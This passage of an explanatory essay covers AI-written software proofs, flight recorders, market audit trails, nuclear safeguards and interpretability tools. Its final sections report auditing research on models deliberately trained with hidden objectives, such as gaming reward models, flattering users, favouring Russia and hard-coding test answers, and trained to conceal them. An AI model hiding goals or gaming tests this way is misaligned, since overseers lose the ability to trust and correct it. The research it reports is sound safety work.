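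The project turned the fuzz tests into specifications. A fuzz test is a short program that passes an input to the library. A fuzzer runs the test on some inputs, but Claude had to prove that it would end normally for every input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that this rules out crashes, memory errors and failures of assertions, the checks that programmers put in their own code. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), adds that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

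*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines, 375 times as many as seL4's 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications. The comparison overstates Claude's achievement, because most of its proofs show only that a program doesn't crash, while the seL4 team proved that its kernel does exactly what its specification describes.

People can trust a proof of this length without reading it if they trust the checker, which is a small program, and have read the specification. This answers an objection that the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made in the late 1970s. They predicted, correctly, that proofs about programs would be so long and dull that nobody would read them, and concluded that such proofs would never earn the trust mathematicians place in a theorem.

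AI has also given companies more reason to want proofs. Attackers can use AI to find and exploit bugs, and programmers understand less of their software when AI agents write it. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, adds that once writing code is very fast, any further savings have to come from making sure the code is correct.

### What the proofs leave out

A library that passes Anthropic's test could still give wrong answers. An image decoder, for example, might turn every red pixel green without crashing. The proofs cover 239 entry points, so they may not apply to a program that uses the library in a different way. They cover code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few laptops or servers use, and they rely on a simplified model of the processor and of Linux. Fixing a bug in a library's source code helps all its users, but the guarantee doesn't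 automatically carry over to other machines.

The specification can also be wrong. In the absolute value example, a programmer who forgot to require that the result equal *x* or −*x* could prove a function correct even if it always returned zero. If one AI model writes the program, the specification and the proof, it can repeat a misunderstanding in all three, and the checker will accept the proof. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the difficult part is now deciding what to prove and how to model the program. Their company sells that service, but the point is sound.

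People may also think a proof covers more than it does. In October 2025 the makers of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving cryptographically that a computation ran correctly, announced a project to verify all its core processor components. The system turned out to have a bug, and Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, explains that the project had established strong security properties only for certain parts of the system. Even seL4's proof assumes that the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written machine code are correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about these methods, yet writes that hearing that someone has verified a system does not fill him with confidence in it.

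### Underbuilt or too expensive

Before AI could write proofs, full verification was too expensive for most software. The seL4 team estimated that a second kernel would cost $127 per line. At that rate, a program with a million lines would cost $127 million. Few programs of that size do enough harm to justify the expense, even counting the harm to outsiders. Some tools already existed, because universities and public research institutes had paid to develop Isabelle and Rocq.

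The world more plausibly had too few proofs of small, widely shared pieces of code. At $127 per line, proving all of OpenSSL would have cost over $60 million, far more than its foundation could pay, but proving the 10,000 lines most exposed to attackers would have cost about $1.3 million. OpenSSL's Heartbleed bug left roughly half a million websites vulnerable. If each spent $100 of staff time replacing keys and passwords, the total was $50 million. The proof might have cost several times more than this estimate, because OpenSSL, unlike the seL4 kernel, wasn't designed to be easy to verify. Someone would also have had to choose the right 10,000 lines in advance.

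More public money could have made the tools easier to use. Any company could have used the improvements, so no single one had enough reason to pay for them. Such grants probably would not have cut the cost of proofs as much as language models did, which AI companies built mainly for other purposes. So the tools were probably somewhat underbuilt, but a larger budget in 2005 would not have made proofs cheap enough for ordinary software.

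The remaining gaps are mostly in software whose owners have little reason to act. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* asks philanthropists to pay experts to secure widely used open-source code, as well as commercial products such as industrial control systems and the software of small banks and hospitals. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and only where there are concrete plans to adopt the verified version. It also recommends paying for tests of how well AI writes specifications, because an easily produced proof still wouldn't protect anyone if it proved the wrong property.

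## Expert tools that found paying users, and how other industries equip inspectors

Some expert tools have sold well for decades even though they take weeks to learn and cost more than the alternatives. Examples are the Bloomberg Terminal, a system for people who trade and analyse investments, and MATLAB, a program for engineering calculations. Any explanation of why NLS and Lisp machines failed has to be consistent with the success of these tools. Inspectors' tools are harder to sell, because an inspector doesn't profit from finding a fault and the people under inspection may prefer that nobody finds it.

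### The Bloomberg Terminal

The terminal combines live prices, news, financial data, analysis and trading. DominionFX, a trading website, describes a dark screen full of information, a special keyboard and many typed commands. To look up a company, a user types its ticker symbol, presses a coloured key for the type of investment, types a short code such as DES for "description", and presses a green key marked GO. A beginner could not guess most of the codes, but a user who knows them can jump straight to any of thousands of screens, much as Engelbart's users did with two-letter commands.

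A single Bloomberg Terminal subscription costs $2,665 a month, or $31,980 a year, according to CostBench's *All Bloomberg Terminal Plans & Pricing*. ThePricer gives the same annual price for 2025, up 6.5 percent from the year before. DominionFX reports about 350,000 subscriptions worldwide and a rate of about $28,320 a year for customers with several terminals. These figures are second-hand, from price guides and a trading site. If they are roughly right, the terminal brings in about $10 billion a year, and a new feature that cost $20 million to build would cost $57 per subscription. In the earlier example of a Lisp machine with 1,000 buyers, a $20 million feature would cost $20,000 per buyer.

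The user's employer pays for the subscription and keeps the profit. For a fund manager who invests $500 million, raising the year's return by less than a hundredth of a percentage point is enough to cover the subscription. No employer could measure so small an effect, but traders see their profits and losses every day, and they notice when a late price or missed news costs them more than a year's subscription.

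If a trader spent forty hours learning the commands, at $150 an hour, the time would cost $6,000, less than a fifth of the first year's fee. The commands are the same at every bank, so traders can still use them when they change jobs, whereas people who learned Engelbart's keyset had almost nowhere else to use it.

The terminal's power only partly explains its success. Traders also negotiate with one another through its messaging system, so anyone who cancels a subscription loses touch with the people they trade with. Bloomberg also had help with its early costs from a customer, the investment bank Merrill Lynch, which took the first 20 terminals and later paid $30 million for 30 percent of the company. Bloomberg originally built its own terminals, but unlike Symbolics, it turned its product into software for ordinary PCs in time to benefit from cheap hardware.

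### MATLAB

The mathematician Cleve Moler wrote MATLAB in the late 1970s so his students at the University of New Mexico could use two libraries of matrix routines, developed with public research money, without writing Fortran programs. Jack Little, a control engineer, saw a use for MATLAB in his own field and rewrote it for the PC with a colleague, Steve Bangert. The three founded MathWorks in 1984 to sell it.

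Suppose an engineer is designing cruise control for a car. In MATLAB, she can describe how the car responds to the accelerator in a few lines, simulate a hill, plot the speed, and adjust the controller until the car stops overshooting the set speed. In C, she would first have to write or find routines to solve the equations and draw the graph. With Simulink, a companion product, she can draw the controller as a diagram and have the software generate the code that runs in the car.

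Her employer pays around $1,000 a year for a basic commercial licence, and more for add-ons for particular fields. If her time costs $75 an hour, the basic licence pays for itself once it saves her 14 hours a year. Managers can count the hours saved, and they also notice when a simulation reveals a fault before anyone has built a prototype.

The employer has to do very little of the training. MathWorks sells universities cheap campus-wide licences, and students learn MATLAB in courses they have to take anyway. By the time a car company hires them, *L* is close to zero. This early training also protects MathWorks from free rivals. GNU Octave has been able to run much MATLAB code since the 1990s, and Python has taken over most of machine learning, but companies with years of Simulink models and a supply of trained graduates have little reason to switch.

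### What the successful tools have in common

Both tools meet the adoption condition, *vT* > *L* + *p*, by a wide margin. The yearly gain per user, *v*, is high because each user handles a lot of money or earns a high salary. The period of use, *T*, is long because people stay in finance or engineering for many years and use the tool most days. Buyers can see at least part of the payoff in a trade or a finished design, and the organisation that pays for the tool also gains from it. Intel was in the same position when it paid to verify its chips after the Pentium recall.

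If Engelbart was right about what a trained group could do, NLS met the first of these conditions, but his customers could not see the gain before they paid for it. Lisp machines met nearly all of them for a few years, then failed because a cheaper computer offered most of the same benefits. So the conditions help a tool find buyers but do not keep it from being replaced. They also come from two products that attract attention because they succeeded, and some forgotten tools may have met them too.

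A tool can meet the conditions without having an easy interface. Bloomberg and MathWorks had to make their tools worth learning, and both found ways for users to keep using their skills when they changed employers.

### Buyers who want too many features

Customers sometimes choose products with too many features, even if they also wrongly reject some powerful tools. *Feature Fatigue* (Thompson, Hamilton and Rust, 2005) found that before using a product, people cared more about what it could do, and after using it, they cared more about how easy it was to use. They therefore tended to choose products that were too complicated to satisfy them. In one experiment, participants were at first more inclined to choose a digital video player with 21 features than one with seven (*Which Features Increase Customer Retention?*, MIT Sloan Management Review).

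Suppose a buyer scores the 21-feature player 9 out of 10 for capability and 4 for ease of use, and the seven-feature player 5 and 8. In the shop, the buyer gives capability 70 percent of the weight and ease of use 30 percent, so the 21-feature player wins by 7.5 to 5.9. At home, capability gets only 40 percent, and the seven-feature player wins by 6.8 to 6.0. These invented numbers show how someone can regret a purchase without having misjudged either product.

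Roland Rust said in Entrepreneur's *Create a Product Your Customers Will Want* that even the most tech-savvy students preferred the simplest products once they had used them. But these students were trying out music and video players, and ratings from a short trial reflect all the effort of learning a product and hardly any of the years of use that follow. Traders would probably also give a Bloomberg Terminal a poor rating after their first hour with it.

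The finding matters more where one person buys software and another uses it. A manager comparing lists of features may choose a product that the staff then avoid. Rust advised shoppers to try several products before buying, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School (2006). For manufacturers, the experiments suggest making a larger number of specialised products, each with fewer features. That would suit experts, but each extra product has its own fixed cost, spread over fewer buyers.

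### Flight recorders

An airliner carries one recorder for measurements such as speed and altitude and another for sounds in the cockpit. Airlines pay for both. After a crash, investigators use the recordings to find the cause, and most of the benefit goes to people who fly later, often with other airlines.

The chemist David Warren built an early flight recorder at an Australian government laboratory in the 1950s, after several crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner. Australian officials saw little use for it, and pilots disliked the idea of being recorded. Airlines bought recorders in large numbers only once governments required them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) dates voice recorders in the United States to 1966. The first ones kept the last 30 minutes of sound, and later rules raised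 this to two hours.

Two hours of recording is enough after a crash, because the recorder stops when it loses power, but it is often too little after a near miss, because the recorder keeps running. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew landing at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway by mistake and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline realised how serious this was, the recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation. In 2018 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, asked the FAA to require 25 hours. The board listed 14 events since 2003 in which it had lost recordings this way, and by January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more.

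The FAA found that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, and in some cases almost the same. It estimates the rule's total cost at $6.6 million a year. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million, so the rule would be worth its cost if it prevented about one death every two years. Even so, manufacturers of smaller aircraft kept installing two-hour recorders, because a buyer who paid for the longer one would get little of the benefit.

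European rules have required 25-hour recorders on new large aircraft since 2021. The American rule came out in February 2026, after Congress had ordered the change for airliners, and makers of smaller aircraft have until 2029. According to Airways' *U.S. Mandates 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called for the longer recorders on existing aircraft too, just after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024. That aircraft's recorder had also overwritten the event.

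The cost of refitting depends on whose count of aircraft is right. The FAA counted 23,273, which would cost $582 million at $25,000 each. The NTSB counted 13,500, which would cost $338 million. L3Harris, which makes recorders and would sell more of them if aircraft were refitted, counted 8,243, which would cost $206 million. Congress has ordered airlines to refit their aircraft by 2030. The FAA did not extend this requirement to other operators.

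Pilots' unions objected that airlines could use the recordings to discipline crews, and that pilots who feared this would talk less openly in the cockpit. FAA rules already forbid the agency to use recordings for fines or against a pilot's licence, but the agency does not control what an airline does with its own recorders. The industry's objections affected when the rule took effect and which aircraft it covered. They did not make the recordings worse, because a technical standard sets what a recorder must do and an independent board examines the recorder.

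### The Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010 the American stock market lost nearly $1 trillion and soon recovered it. Some shares fell to $1 while others rose above $100,000. Schiffrin (2025) writes in *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) needed months to reconstruct what had happened, largely because it lacked the tools and data. In 2012 the SEC ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA, which oversees brokers, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single record of trading in all the markets.

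Exchanges and brokers report each time they receive, pass on, change, cancel or carry out an order, and the software links the reports into one history. This lets investigators detect spoofing, in which a trader places large orders to move the price and cancels them before anyone can accept them. An older system that regulators still use covers only completed trades, so it omits the cancelled orders.

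The exchanges hired a contractor, Thesys, and stopped working with it in early 2019. A FINRA subsidiary took over, and reporting began in 2020. The exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, after a bureaucratic process that lasted 14 years, according to Sherwood News' *The SEC's state-of-the-art market monitoring system is fully operational*.

How far the project went over budget is disputed. In 2016 the SEC expected the system to cost $37.5 million to $65 million to build. A federal appeals court ruling, *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Brasher, 2025), puts the cost of building it at $518 million by the end of 2022, nearly eight times the top estimate. But the accounts in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) show that most of that money went on running the system. The SEC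 calculates that building it cost $58.6 million in 2016 dollars, which is within the estimated range. This figure is too low because it leaves out about $75 million that the exchanges wrote off on Thesys's work. With that included, building the system cost about twice the top estimate.

Running costs rose much further, from an estimated $55.8 million a year to a 2025 budget of more than $248 million, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). This was partly because the designers planned for 14.6 trillion records a year and the system received 154 trillion in 2024. In early 2024, price quotes from options dealers made up 63 percent of the events it recorded. The SEC and the exchanges later made it cheaper to handle these quotes and to store data, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million, more than a third lower. Trading kept growing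 during the cuts, so they could probably have saved money earlier.

Nobody with the power to cut the system's costs had to pay all of them. The SEC decided what data the system must collect but paid nothing towards it. The exchanges and FINRA owned the system and had one vote each. FINRA (2026) points out that four groups of exchanges hold 21 of the 28 votes and that two groups together can block any major decision. Brokers had no vote, although a 2023 funding rule would have let the exchanges pass their whole share of the costs on to brokers. The appeals court struck that rule down in July 2025, partly because the SEC had not justified letting brokers bear the full cost. Under the replacement rule, the exchange (or FINRA), the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third. The brokers' payments stop in March 2028 unless the SEC acts, and opponents have challenged the new rule in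 court.

These fees also exclude what brokers spend preparing their own reports. Citadel Securities, a trading firm that has fought the fees, notes that in 2016 the SEC expected brokers to bear 90 percent of all CAT-related costs even if they paid nothing towards the central system.

It is hard to tell what regulators have got for the money. FINRA writes that the CAT has "undoubtedly strengthened" the detection of fraud, insider trading and manipulation, but its letter gives no count of cases. The data was good enough for FINRA to shut down its own older audit trail in 2021. But privacy and security concerns led the SEC to remove customers' names and addresses from the CAT, so investigators have to ask brokers for them. The SEC made 5,109 requests through a separate, older system in 2024, compared with 3,722 in 2014. In April 2026, the SEC asked the public whether to replace the CAT altogether.

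### Nuclear safeguards

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries are not secretly turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. They compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and they leave cameras and seals to show on their next visit whether anyone has moved anything. Some of their instruments have hardly any use outside inspections. One viewer, developed with help from Canada and Sweden, detects the faint ultraviolet glow of spent fuel under water, helping inspectors spot dummy fuel assemblies.

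A company could not make much money selling such a device to a few hundred inspectors. The IAEA's member states pay for safeguards through compulsory contributions that depend mainly on national wealth, not on how many reactors a country has. These contributions came to roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s. More than 20 governments and the European Commission also run support programmes that develop equipment and train staff. The United States started the first in 1977. These governments pay the fixed cost because they share in the benefit when other countries are inspected well.

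The equipment still missed the most important case of its time, Iraq's secret weapons programme. Inspectors learned of it after the Gulf War in 1991. It had been run partly at a site they visited regularly, but they had been checking only the material Iraq declared. The IAEA then adopted a much more sensitive method, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and laboratories check the cloths for tiny particles of uranium. In 2003 this method revealed highly enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. Iran said the uranium came from second-hand imported parts, and later evidence largely supported that explanation. The finding still exposed a purchase that Iran had kept secret.

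The IAEA has also managed a large software project without the CAT's troubles. Between 2015 and 2018 it replaced its old safeguards databases for about €40 million. The two systems are not really comparable, since the IAEA handles a tiny fraction of the CAT's data, but the IAEA also owned its system, paid for it and was its main user.

Inspected countries have a say in what inspectors can install. The IAEA sometimes shares instruments with a plant's operator to save money, but it must then be able to confirm independently that the data is genuine. That check protects the quality of the measurements but doesn't stop a country from having the equipment removed. In June 2022 Iran had the agency take down 27 cameras, and inspectors lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

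### What replaces a willing buyer

An inspector's tool can be as valuable per user as a Bloomberg Terminal, but it usually lacks a buyer who feels the benefit, which may be a crash or a fraud that never happens. Inspectors also often have less stable careers than Terminal users. The IAEA generally limits professional staff to about seven years, so it has to keep training new users.

In all three cases, people could see the need for better tools only after something had gone wrong. The Comet crashes, the 2010 market collapse and the discovery in Iraq showed the value of better inspection tools, much as a profitable trade shows the value of Bloomberg. A law or treaty then created the demand that would otherwise have come from willing buyers. Legal requirements tend to set a minimum that few people exceed, which is why recorders stayed at two hours long after longer ones became cheap.

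Industry money seems to have done less harm than divided control. Airlines pay for recorders but don't decide what the recorders must capture. The CAT suffered because the SEC set the requirements, the exchanges ran the project and brokers were to pay much of the bill. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, published by the brokers' trade association SIFMA, argues that the SEC should take over both the system and its funding, and FINRA agrees. Brokers and FINRA would both save money, but the change would also make the SEC accountable for the cost of the data it requires. The CAT would then depend on Congress for its budget, which is also risky. The IAEA's member states held its budget almost flat in real terms from 1985 to 2003, even as inspectors took on much more work in the years after Iraq.

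## Interpretability tools, who builds them and whether they help

Researchers have to rebuild part of an interpretability tool for almost every new AI model, whereas a nuclear inspector can use the same camera at any plant. A small, grant-funded team maintains the best-known shared collection of these tools. AI companies give away others, and one start-up has raised $200 million in two funding rounds to sell its own. It is less certain that the tools help overseers find faults they would otherwise miss.

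### One session, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know how Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, correctly predicts "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", even though the nearest noun is singular.

The model represents each word as an activation of 2,304 numbers, which its 26 layers revise in turn. The researcher picks a layer and records the activation for "cabinet", the last word before the verb. She can't learn much from any single number, because the model uses each one for many purposes.

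She therefore breaks the activation into features with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that works like a dictionary. Each of its roughly 16,000 entries is a direction, which is itself a list of 2,304 numbers. The autoencoder approximates the activation *x* by adding up a few of these directions in different strengths:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *d*₁ is the first direction, *f*₁ is its non-negative strength, and *b* is a constant. In the simplest version, training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so perhaps 60 of the 16,000 features stay active on a given word. With so few active, each is more likely to represent something a person can recognise.

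The features in the dictionary have no labels, so the next step is to add them. Software collects the passages in which a feature is strongest and passes them to a language model, which describes what they have in common. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 2B seems to become active at the end of plural subjects. Each label is a guess, and a second model can score it by using the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* adds a score based on how changing the feature affects the original model's output. This score can explain some features that the older methods miss.

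Finally, the researcher sets the plural feature to zero and lets the model continue. If the model now writes "is", the feature influenced the verb. If it still writes "are", the label may be wrong, or the model may hold the same information elsewhere. She can also strengthen a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation, which researchers call steering.

### Explanations in plain English

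People need training to make sense of a page of features. In May 2026 Anthropic released a method that turns an activation directly into a few short paragraphs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that it uses two modified copies of the model. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate copy. The score is

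1 − (error of the rebuilt activation) ÷ (error of always guessing the average activation),

so 0 means the description was no help and 1 means a perfect copy. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers tried the method on a couplet. Given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the second with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. In one case, the model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked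 only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

The descriptions are easy to read but often wrong in their details. One for the same couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The descriptions spare users from learning to read feature pages, but users still need to learn which claims to trust.

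### What a new model makes obsolete

A sparse autoencoder is made for one layer of one model, so when a new model comes out, someone has to train new autoencoders, collect example passages for every feature and label the features again. The team behind the website Neuronpedia planned 40 million feature pages with automatic labels for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's set of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, according to the team's grant request on Manifund, *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*. At a tenth of a cent each, the labels alone would cost $40,000.

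Anthropic's newer method needs no labels, but it must still be trained for each new model. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, or 576 processor-hours, which would come to about $1,700 at $3 an hour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the cost may be prohibitive for the largest models. Using the method also takes a lot of computation, since it writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every token it explains. Explaining a 10,000-token transcript in full would produce about 5 million tokens of commentary.

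The descriptions seem to remain useful when a company retrains the same model, although the researchers did not study this closely. The work has to start again with a new generation of models, much as Symbolics had to pay for a new processor with every generation of chips.

### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia lets anyone do much of such a session in a web browser. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, describes turning labelling into a game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game served only one narrow research question, so in early 2024 Lin closed it and began building for interpretability researchers. The team admitted in *Announcing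 Neuronpedia*, which introduced the new version, that its automatic labels were "not currently amazing".

In March 2025 the Neuronpedia team published all its code and data, after putting most other major changes on hold for two months to get the code ready. Until then, every research group that wanted a new feature had needed Neuronpedia's engineers to build it. The team hoped researchers would now write such features themselves. The site covered 11 models at the time and lists 40 today.

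In August 2026 the team released interp-engine, the software that records and changes activations for the site. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that it processes text more than 40 times as fast as Transformers, a widely used open-source library, on the large model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It offers 34 standard points for reading or changing activations, whichever company designed the model, so researchers don't have to write separate code for each model. The team compared its results with those of other programs on more than 50 models and found several errors in the other programs, so researchers who relied on those programs may have been studying incorrect values.

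Very few people do this work. The request for Gemma Scope funding lists a team of three: Lin, Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges. In a comment on a later grant, Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, the funder regretted that Tigges, the main team member with a research background, was leaving, but was glad that another researcher wanted to join.

Lin at first relied on a three-month grant and paid some of the bills himself. Neuronpedia now lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. All are philanthropic funders except Anthropic, which also supplies some of the site's most prominent tools. The project's public fundraising page, *Decode*, lists a single donor, a researcher whose dictionaries are on the site.

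### Tools that laboratories give away

Two researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme built circuit tracer, which shows how a model's features affect one another. In the usual example, a prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the software draws a graph in which a "Dallas" feature strengthens a "Texas" feature, which helps produce the answer "Austin". A user can then weaken the "Texas" feature and see whether the answer changes. Neuronpedia added an interface for circuit tracer in 2025. A team at Fudan University in China has since released its own version, which also covers attention, the part of a model that moves information between words.

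Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides ready-made dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. It also includes transcoders, which imitate one step of a model's computation using features, so researchers can trace how one feature leads to another. Gemma 4 has since come out, and the dictionaries Neuronpedia lists for it come from one researcher, David Chanin. Alibaba has released dictionaries for its Qwen models.

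OpenAI's older tools have fared worse. *Microscope* offered pictures of every significant layer and neuron in eight image-recognition networks. It is unclear whether OpenAI formally retired it, but it would be little help with today's language models. *Transformer Debugger* describes a tool from OpenAI's Superalignment team that let researchers explore small language models before writing any code. They could investigate why a model had produced one word rather than another, then switch off parts of the model to check. According to Ecosyste.ms' *openai/transformer-debugger*, OpenAI last changed the code in June 2024, weeks after it had broken up the team. More than 4,000 people had bookmarked the project.

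Researchers stayed interested in interpretability tools after OpenAI stopped work on Transformer Debugger. SourcePulse's *TransformerLens* shows that the rival library of that name, which its users maintain, received 36 proposed changes in one month of 2026. Between them, TransformerLens, circuit tracer and Neuronpedia now do most of what Transformer Debugger did, and they do it for larger models. Other free tools, rather than a cheaper product, therefore probably superseded it. A company that gives a tool away can stop work on it without losing any paying customers, so it is risky for an overseer to depend on such a tool.

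### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up, raised $50 million in 2025, less than a year after it was founded. Menlo Ventures led the round and Anthropic took part. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* describes its product, Ember, as a platform that gives customers direct access to the features inside a model, so they can change its behavior or improve its performance. In February 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that the company now sells a "model design environment", with one part that looks for flaws during training and another that monitors the finished model in use.

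Goodfire's customers build models and want to improve them. Goodfire says it halved a model's rate of false statements in one recent project. It also examined a model that the healthcare company Prima Mente had built to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments, and found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments. Prima Mente learned how its product worked and gained a new scientific lead. A buyer like this keeps much of the benefit, as a bank does with a Bloomberg Terminal.

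Auditors looking for hidden faults in someone else's model are less obvious customers, but they can benefit from Goodfire's work because the company has published free dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The funding rounds show that investors expect a market for interpretability, but not that the tools help overseers.

### The auditing game

To test whether a tool helps an auditor, researchers need a model whose fault they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a game in which one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it.

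Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included invented documents about a University of Oxford study of reward models, the software that scores a model's answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 things that supposedly raise a reward model's score, such as chocolate in a recipe, or lower it, such as advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these and to hide this. To win, an auditor had to discover that the target was trying to score well with its reward model, not just notice a symptom such as chocolate in every recipe.

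*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore gave the job to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). A single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. If agents succeeded independently, just four would have a 43 percent chance of at least one success, so the extra agents helped less than one might expect. The agents may have tended to miss the same things, or the correct report may have been hard to recognise among the others.

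Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning. But the sparse autoencoder helped only when its own training data included the invented documents, so it may have worked mostly as a roundabout way of searching them. In a real audit, no single set of documents may be to blame, or the auditor may not have the data.

Anthropic's newer method did better on this point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game with a different agent and gave it no training data. The agent won 12 to 15 percent of the time with the plain-English descriptions and less than 3 percent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found a description of this as a known reward-model bias. The result depended on reading the right layer, since descriptions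 from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them.

A simple text search could still beat the new method. When the agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, they often found the answer almost at once, and the descriptions did not help. Agents that could search all of the training data did worse, because they looked mainly in the later data.

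### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on one unusual model. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours included flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only praise. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. All of them then received either weaker or stronger training not to confess.

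An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each target and submitted up to ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools and ran each one 16 times on every target, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

Several of the tools change how the agent talks to the target without examining its internals. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. With text completion, the target continues ordinary text outside any conversation. With user sampling, the target writes what a user might say. In the enhanced version of each tool, a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them and gives the agent the results. Another tool, Petri, supplies summaries of test conversations it has already held with the target.

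| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools that use activations never matched the best of the others. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by more than three points. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points. With only 224 runs per tool, that gap could easily be chance.

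Sparse autoencoders did help with some behaviours. One model was biased against AI regulation, and in one set of tests the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 with a list of active features, many of them about regulation and government. However, the agent succeeded in 15 runs by prefilling with a helper.

Some tools that worked well alone did little to help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They tested each tool alone by having a language model judge whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. In an audit, however, the agent also has to use the tool and draw the right conclusion from its output. The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often and pursued leads from the summaries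 instead of its own. Steering towards honesty led models to confess to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.

The agent also misread good evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The list of features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another target grew more and more cheerful during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent reported flattery instead.

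A stronger agent or an experienced person might have made fewer of these mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a user study of how often human auditors misread such tools. The hidden behaviours were also artificial, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that a fault introduced by brief extra training may be easier to find inside a model than one that develops gradually.

### Use in audits before release

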